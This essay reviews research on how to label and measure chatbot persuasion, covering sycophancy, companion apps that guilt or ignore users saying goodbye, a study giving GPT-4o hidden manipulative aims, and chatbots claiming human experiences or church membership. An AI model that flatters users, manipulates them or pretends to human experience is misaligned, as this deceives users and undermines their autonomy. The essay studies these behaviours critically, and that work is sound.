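The author labeled only the text that raters had highlighted as making a reply seem encouraging or discouraging, so every reply was likely to contain something persuasive. The sample also contained an unusual number of forceful replies. Sixteen of the 28 (57%) had scores of 1, 2, 6 or 7. In the full set of replies, Israelsen and colleagues describe Grok 4.20's share of such scores as unusually high, at more than 20% for every religion. We therefore can't infer from the 28 out of 28 result how often models use these principles when people ask about religion.

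The zeros are uncertain too, because even in a random sample, finding no cases among 28 replies would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. The paper contains a reply outside the sample that looks like unity. Asked about moving from agnosticism to the Latter-day Saint faith, DeepSeek v3.1 wrote that "we believe in continuing revelation", as if it were a member.

The author also applied some labels broadly. The consistency label covers both a reply telling a Hindu that becoming Bahá'í is "not a rejection of your past" and a warning to a Buddhist that Islam has "fundamentally different metaphysical foundations". Both compare the new religion with the old one, but the first encourages conversion and the second discourages it. A reply that scored 4, the neutral midpoint, also received this label for suggesting that a Sikh compare the two faiths and reflect on what resonated. That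 suggestion could be persuasion or ordinary advice about a difficult decision.

The commitment labels have the problem the soap experiment revealed. Israelsen and colleagues count suggestions to read a holy book or attend a service, because small steps may increase a person's investment in the new faith. But the conversations ended after one reply, so no user took any of these steps. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how much such language influences people.

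In a stronger analysis, several coders would label whole replies to both versions of each question without seeing the scores. If consistency arguments for switching were common in one direction and rare in the other, they might help explain why the models seem to favour some religions.

### Tests for a valid label

As a first test, a valid persuasion label should be clearly more common in messages that argue for something than in control text of similar length on the same subject. Logical Appeal hasn't passed this test. More distinctive labels, such as threats, would probably do better, since manuals and encyclopedia entries rarely contain threats.

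If researchers claim that a tactic influences people, its label should also predict changes in belief or behaviour, though the relationship is unlikely to be strong. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed meta-analyses of choices that writers make in persuasive messages. The average correlation with persuasiveness was typically about 0.10, or 1% of the variation in outcomes. Even with perfect labels, a study needs nearly 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. The effects were also inconsistent, so the choice that worked better on average could work worse in a new study, even when researchers specified several conditions that might matter.

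A label can therefore be accurate and still fail to predict persuasion in a particular study. In the agent networks, messages containing liking were more common in successful runs when there was one persuader (by 10 to 13 percentage points) and less common when there were two (by 3 to 7 points). This may mean that liking works differently under competition, or that the label is poor. The topic could also affect the result, since the persuaders' choice of principles depended heavily on it. The targets were also language models, which may not respond as people do. When *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* repeated the soap experiment with simulated participants, only 8.3% of those who had completed the small task agreed to the home visit.

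People's ratings of how convincing a chatbot is don't reliably show how much it influences them. Participants in the experiment by Maier and colleagues found LLM advisers more convincing than human ones, and the LLMs gave more facts and more often justified their recommendations. Yet participants' donations didn't differ between those who had talked to an LLM, a person or nobody. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot designed to influence moral judgements changed people's values, although they rated it no more convincing or likeable than a control chatbot. That comparison involved only 53 people, so it could have missed a small difference in the ratings.

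If the tactic has an effect, outcomes should change when researchers assign it at random. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested flattering agreement in a similar way. Participants discussed a real situation from their own lives with an AI over eight exchanges. The sycophantic version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". According to the title, sycophancy made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI. But these instructions changed the AI's opinion as well as its manner, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from liking. To isolate liking, researchers could keep the advice the same and change only the compliments.

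Coders can confirm that only one version contains the compliments. Participants can report how much they liked the chatbot, and researchers can test whether liking explains any change in participants' decisions. The experiment should include many conversations, because a result from one pair of messages may depend on their wording.

How much testing a label needs depends on what researchers want to claim. To measure how often chatbots threaten users, they need only a label that reliably separates threats from other text, because a threat that frightens nobody is still a threat. They also need experimental evidence if they want to claim that these threats change what users do.

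## Influence that the inherited categories leave out

The inherited lists include threats but leave out some of the ways chatbots may influence people. One is describing unsponsored books flatly, as the AI booksellers did. Another is giving a lot of information quickly, which gave the AI its lead over expert persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Other candidates concern what the chatbot claims to be, how it treats the user, what happens over many conversations, and what the user does. A candidate deserves a new label only if no existing label covers it and coders can agree on it. Researchers can claim that it persuades people only if it also predicts an effect.

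### Claims to be human and claims to be neutral

A chatbot that writes "when I gave up smoking, the first week was the hardest" claims an experience it never had. A coder could label this as testimony or liking, and would label as unity the case where a chatbot wrote "we believe" about the Latter-day Saint faith. These labels describe the appeals well enough, but they don't record that the speaker never smoked and belongs to no church. Adding one yes-or-no question would fix this: does the chatbot claim a human body, life story or group membership? Claims about feelings are harder to code, because "I'm glad you asked" may be only a polite formula and people disagree about whether a language model can feel anything. Coders should mark these claims without judging whether they are true.

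*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) measures 13 behaviours that make a system seem human. A language model played the user in eight scenarios and held hundreds of five-turn conversations with each of four systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three LLM judges labelled the systems' messages for every behaviour except the use of first-person pronouns, which needed only a simple count. Several turns are useful because a chatbot may claim feelings only after the user has confided in it.

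The researchers also had 1,101 people talk to a system that behaved either very much or very little like a human, to see whether the counts matched people's impressions. Few persuasion labels are checked this way. But the check covers only how human a system seems, so the effect on persuasion remains untested. It also doesn't show that people would agree with the LLM judges' labels.

A chatbot can also gain influence by seeming impartial. Stanford University (2025) describes a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to messages opposing their views when told that the messages came from AI. They thought AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading than a person. Cialdini's principle of authority covers only the first of these impressions, though Aristotle's ethos can cover all three.

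In that study, the impression came from being told who the author was. A coder who reads only the message would find nothing to label, so researchers should record what each user believed about the speaker. Coders could also mark explicit claims of neutrality, such as "I don't have political opinions". Coders would probably agree on which statements count, but neither their agreement nor the effect of such claims has been tested. An experiment could test the effect by adding a claim of neutrality to only some conversations.

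### Agreement that follows the user

Sycophancy is agreement that depends on what the user thinks instead of on the evidence. Inherited lists have labels for the words a sycophant uses, such as compliments and affirmation. They can't show whether the chatbot would have said the opposite to someone with the opposite view. That requires a comparison:

sycophancy = share of replies endorsing a claim when the user supports it − share endorsing it when the user opposes it

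Suppose one chatbot endorses a claim in 80% of replies, whatever the user thinks, and another endorses it in 80% of replies to supporters of the claim but only 30% of replies to opponents. The difference between supporters and opponents is 0 percentage points for the first chatbot and 50 for the second, but a coder who saw only conversations with supporters would find the same rate of agreement in both.

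The comparison isn't necessary when the user is plainly wrong. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. The seven models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it, which a test with a single question would miss.

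Such figures depend heavily on the coding unit. Suppose that each conversation has ten responses and that 12.3% of responses affirm the false statement. If the lapses are independent, about 73% of conversations contain at least one (1 − 0.877¹⁰). If the lapses fill some conversations entirely and the rest have none, only 12.3% do. Researchers should therefore report the rates per response and per conversation, along with the turn at which the model first gave way.

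Chatbots can also push back when users challenge them. MIT Sloan reports on a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to check a model's suggestions for a business case. The more they challenged the model, the more forcefully it defended its original answer. Coding each message separately would record the model's arguments, but not that they were responses to a challenge. A codebook could treat the user's objection and the chatbot's next reply as one unit and record whether the chatbot gave in, gave new reasons or only repeated itself more forcefully.

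Some evidence suggests that sycophancy affects people. *AI affirms our own viewpoints and harms willingness to resolve conflict* (Daniel, 2026) reports a study finding that chatbots validate users' views more than other people might, with worrying consequences for how users handle disputes. In a small study of 33 people described in UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), GPT-4 agreed with users more often than human persuaders did, and users found their conversations with it more pleasant. GPT-4 also wrote about four times as many sentences and gave more practical help, so its success can't be credited to agreement alone.

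Sycophancy is a strong candidate for a new label, provided that the label refers to the comparison and not to the words. Human agreement on it is untested, but raters in the study by Jones and colleagues agreed moderately well on two closely related strategies, flattery and acknowledging the target's point. Flattery was the strategy most closely linked with success.

### When users try to leave

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) covers a narrower situation. It examines how companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, respond when the user says goodbye. GPT played the user. After the chatbot had replied four times, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the response. They collected 200 responses from each of six apps, and two coders derived six manipulative tactics from them. Four of these show that the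 inherited labels fit some tactics better than others.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Nearest inherited label |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of missing out | Hints at a benefit or reward for staying | Scarcity, or Marwell and Schmitt's promise |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | Guilt induction |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Asks questions that press the user to answer | Negative emotion appeal, loosely |
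| Ignoring the farewell | Carries on as if the user had not said goodbye | None |

Ignoring a user's farewell is the tactic with the strongest case for a new label. "What shall we cook tonight?" is an innocent question in a conversation about dinner and becomes a tactic only because the user has just said goodbye, so coders need to see the farewell and the response together. Guilt and hinted rewards are familiar from human persuasion, although a chatbot that says it will be hurt is also making a claim about its own feelings.

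As with the bookselling codes, two new coders would have to test the list on new responses. The sample is also small for ranking the apps. With 200 responses each, two apps would need to differ by about 10 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The effect of a companion app's reply to a goodbye is unusually easy to measure, because the user has said they plan to stop and every later message shows that they stayed. Researchers have to vary the replies at random, since a user who keeps writing may simply have remembered something else to say. They also need real users, because GPT had no need to stop and no attachment to the companion. Its conversations can show what the apps write but not how hard it is for a person to leave.

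Some newer lists describe the chatbot's purpose as well as its words. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) proposes ten categories of hidden intention, including keeping users engaged by reinforcing what they already believe and making a message more persuasive by manufacturing social agreement. In the second case, coders can recognise the social proof but would have to guess the motive. New lists also depend on what their makers find objectionable. *DarkBench* (2025), which tests language models for manipulative design, acknowledges that its choice and definition of patterns may reflect its makers' own perspectives.

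### Manipulation labels and belief change

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether manipulation labels predict changes in belief. Each of 1,035 people in the United States and Britain chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. They then talked with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated the statement again. GPT-4o had a harmful hidden aim, a prosocial hidden aim or no hidden aim, and did or didn't tailor its advice to the person's profile.

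Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o assess all the conversations with prompts from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation and deception. The table shows how closely some of these measures were related to the size of the belief change.

| What GPT-4o looked for | Correlation with belief change |
|---|---|
| Mental manipulation | −0.022 |
| Any unethical persuasion strategy | −0.023 |
| Manipulation, using a prompt designed for courtrooms | 0.039 |
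| Truthfulness, from 1 to 5 | 0.004 |
| Overall persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.137 |

Only overall persuasiveness had a statistically significant correlation, and it accounts for about 2% of the variation. The others are too close to zero to be useful for prediction. With this many conversations, the margin of error is about ±0.06, so the test could easily have missed a correlation of 0.05 but probably not one of 0.2.

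The labels may also capture the idea behind them poorly. GPT-4o assessed conversations it had helped write, and a yes-or-no label for a whole conversation can't distinguish one manipulative sentence from twenty. The outcome was the absolute size of the change, so it counted people who moved away from the chatbot's aim as well as those who moved towards it. Shen and colleagues reasonably conclude that such detectors classify language but don't predict behaviour. As with threats, the labels can still be useful for counting attempts.

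Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each person's final rating directly. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. But the models were also given the starting rating, which by itself helps predict the change, since someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but fall by 95. Comparing these results with predictions from the starting rating alone would show how much the transcript adds.

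One of the main features of manipulation in the taxonomy is that it is hidden, which coders can't detect from the transcript alone. They would need to see the chatbot's instructions, as in the bookselling experiment, to know that advice to invest served someone else's interests.

### What a single turn can't show

Shen and colleagues distinguish between tailoring a single message, adapting within a session, and adapting over a longer period. Most codebooks can cover only the first two. The candidates in this table require more than one conversation.

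| Candidate | Coding unit | Data needed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of remembered personal facts | A reply, together with the earlier message that supplied the fact | Past sessions and whatever the chatbot has stored about the user | The same request with memory switched off |
| Gradual steering | All of one user's conversations on a topic, in order | Dated transcripts, and the user's opinion at several points | Users of a chatbot with no such aim |
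| The same slant repeated to many users | All replies to one question, across users | The company's logs, or the same question sent from many accounts | A reversed version of the question |

**Remembered facts.** The bookselling codebook already has a label for personalization, and its two coders agreed well, but the tastes used to personalize appeared in the same conversation. If a chatbot recommends a quiet holiday in July because the user told it in March about a divorce, a coder who has only the July transcript will see ordinary travel advice. A chatbot may also use a stored fact without mentioning it, and coders can detect this only by comparing its responses with those it gives when memory is switched off.

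The evidence on whether personal information makes a chatbot more persuasive is mixed, and it mostly concerns facts that researchers supplied at the start. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), GPT-4 received personal information about its debating opponents. When it and human debaters were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64.4% of the time (confidence interval about 56% to 72%, converted from odds). Without this information, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as people, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues. The survey also describes research in which political messages tailored to individuals did no better than good generic ones, and the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found only a very small gain from personalization. None of this research tests what happens when a chatbot uses something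 the user confided weeks earlier for another reason.

**Gradual steering.** A chatbot could mention both sides of a dispute in January and only one by March, without any reply that looks unusual. Coders could rate the balance of each reply on a fixed scale, in random order and without dates, and researchers could then plot the ratings over time. Whether small effects add up depends on how long they last. If each conversation moves someone by *d* points, and a share *r* of the accumulated change survives until the next conversation, the total approaches:

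total change = *d* / (1 − *r*)

If each conversation adds half a point, the total is 5 points when 90% of the shift survives and 1 point when half does. The transcripts could be identical in both cases. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation, so their results can't be used to estimate *r*. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people tended to stay close to their initial convictions even after repeated exposure to AI arguments, and the eight-week stealth experiment also found little effect. The evidence so far is therefore against large gradual shifts, at least in established opinions.

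Earlier conversations can also matter by building trust. Jones and colleagues gave each participant four conversations with an adviser before a final test. When participants learned the correct answers after each conversation, they trusted consistently accurate LLMs 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without this feedback, consistently wrong LLMs persuaded participants 48% of the time and consistently accurate ones 38%.

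An LLM's record of correct answers can also make a later falsehood more convincing. In the first experiment, LLMs that had been right four times moved people's confidence about 46 points towards a false answer, compared with 23 points for LLMs with a mixed record. These groups had only 24 and 21 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A coder who read only the final conversation would have no label for the four earlier correct answers.

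**The same slant for many users.** The "framing" category can describe a one-sided reply, but not that a million other people received the same slant. Suppose a thousand people each consult a different human adviser, and each adviser leans five points towards one side or the other at random. The leanings mostly cancel out, and the average lean is typically about 0.16 points (5/√1000). If all thousand people instead ask one chatbot with a five-point lean, the average lean is five points.

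Researchers can measure such a slant by reversing the question, as Israelsen and colleagues did with religious conversion. Refusals should count too, because *Unknown Unknowns* lists declining to discuss sensitive subjects as a method of political manipulation. Measuring the slant's effect is much harder. A slant that changed the vote of one user in 200 would change 50,000 votes among ten million users. In a closely divided electorate, an experiment would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, and nobody has run one that large.

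A sycophantic chatbot pushes users in different directions, so it may have no average slant but still make opposing groups more certain. In experiments described by Stanford University, AI-written messages had their strongest effects on people who already supported the policies. Researchers should therefore report both the average slant and how replies differ between users.

### Users who argue back less

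A chatbot may also persuade people because they argue with it less. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments with S. Jung, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person and others that they were talking to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more.

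They expressed less disagreement, used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but expect an AI's position to be fixed, so they see little point in arguing. By not arguing, they also miss the chance to remind themselves why they held their opinion.

Three further results support this explanation. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or when they had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. The AI lost its relative advantage when participants read a message they couldn't answer. Tomaino reports the direction of these results but not their size, so it's unclear how much of AI's persuasiveness comes from participants arguing less.

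Labels on the persuader's words could not explain the difference, because the same model had the same task in both conditions. The transcripts could still differ, because the model rebuts participants who object but not those who say "good point". Coders might therefore find more counterarguments in the supposedly human persuader's messages. A study that coded only the persuader's messages could wrongly conclude that rebuttals make people harder to persuade.

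The scheme used by Jones and colleagues already has a label for one part of the target's behaviour, disagreement. Targets disagreed with LLMs less often than with people, which fits Tomaino's finding, although the LLMs and people also argued differently. But targets probed the LLMs' arguments more often, so people who argue less aren't necessarily thinking less. Coders should label objections, requests for evidence and the user's own reasons separately.

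Other studies disagree about whether believing in an AI persuader makes a difference:

- In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed an unfounded belief with an AI that the researchers presented as either an AI or a human expert. The reductions in belief were similar, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.
- *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, a study of 554 people, concludes in its full title that this happens "Not Because of but Despite Being Perceived as AI".
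- The researchers writing in Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* found little evidence that persuasion depended on the source being an AI.

Tomaino compared an AI with another participant, while the study of 955 people compared it with an expert. People may not expect to change an expert's mind either. If so, the apparent conflict would support Tomaino's explanation, but an experiment would have to vary the partner's expertise and openness to persuasion separately. It should also vary whether the chatbot claims human experience. If these claims make the chatbot seem able to change its mind, they could encourage users to argue back and so make it less persuasive.

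The user's personality may matter too, but researchers disagree about how. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard were best at resisting persuasion. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* found that such people were more susceptible. The first study used questions with correct answers, while the second used social issues, where someone who enjoys thinking may be more willing to reconsider.

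### Old tactics at greater scale

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still deny that they call for a new taxonomy, because people already use the same methods. Courtiers flattered kings by agreeing with them, salespeople remember customers' children, and con artists tell the truth until a lie is more useful. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that AI models matter because they can scale up talking, the ordinary human way of persuading, and that anyone persuaded in one direction is likely to encounter persuasion in the other.

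Stafford also doubted that the models in earlier studies were especially persuasive, but this point is now dated because AI beat elite debaters in the 2026 experiments. Still, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI does better than experts in studies but finds no evidence of such persuasion outside them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that meaningful influence may be harder to achieve outside experiments.

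The sceptic is right about most of the tactics. The old names still fit flattery, making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, and the use of personal facts, although coding these tactics requires better units and more background data. Invented life stories are also old, and one extra field in the codebook can mark them. Sycophancy is old too, but it is easier to measure in a model than in a person, because researchers can send the same model the same question as two users with opposite views.

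The objection is weaker against reduced arguing. If Tomaino is right, people argue less with a machine because they believe it can't change its mind, and a list of the persuader's tactics has no category for that. People might react the same way to a stubborn human, so the effect may not be unique to AI, but coders can see it only if they label the target's side of the conversation.

The inherited categories also leave out a slant shared across a chatbot's conversations. Newspapers and broadcasters have long given one slant to millions of people, but anyone can buy a newspaper, code it and publish a reply. A chatbot's slant is spread over private conversations that all use different words, and outsiders see very few of them. This also weakens the argument from missing evidence, because a small slant in millions of conversations could change many minds without being noticed. To look for it,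 researchers would need company logs or would have to send the same questions from many accounts.
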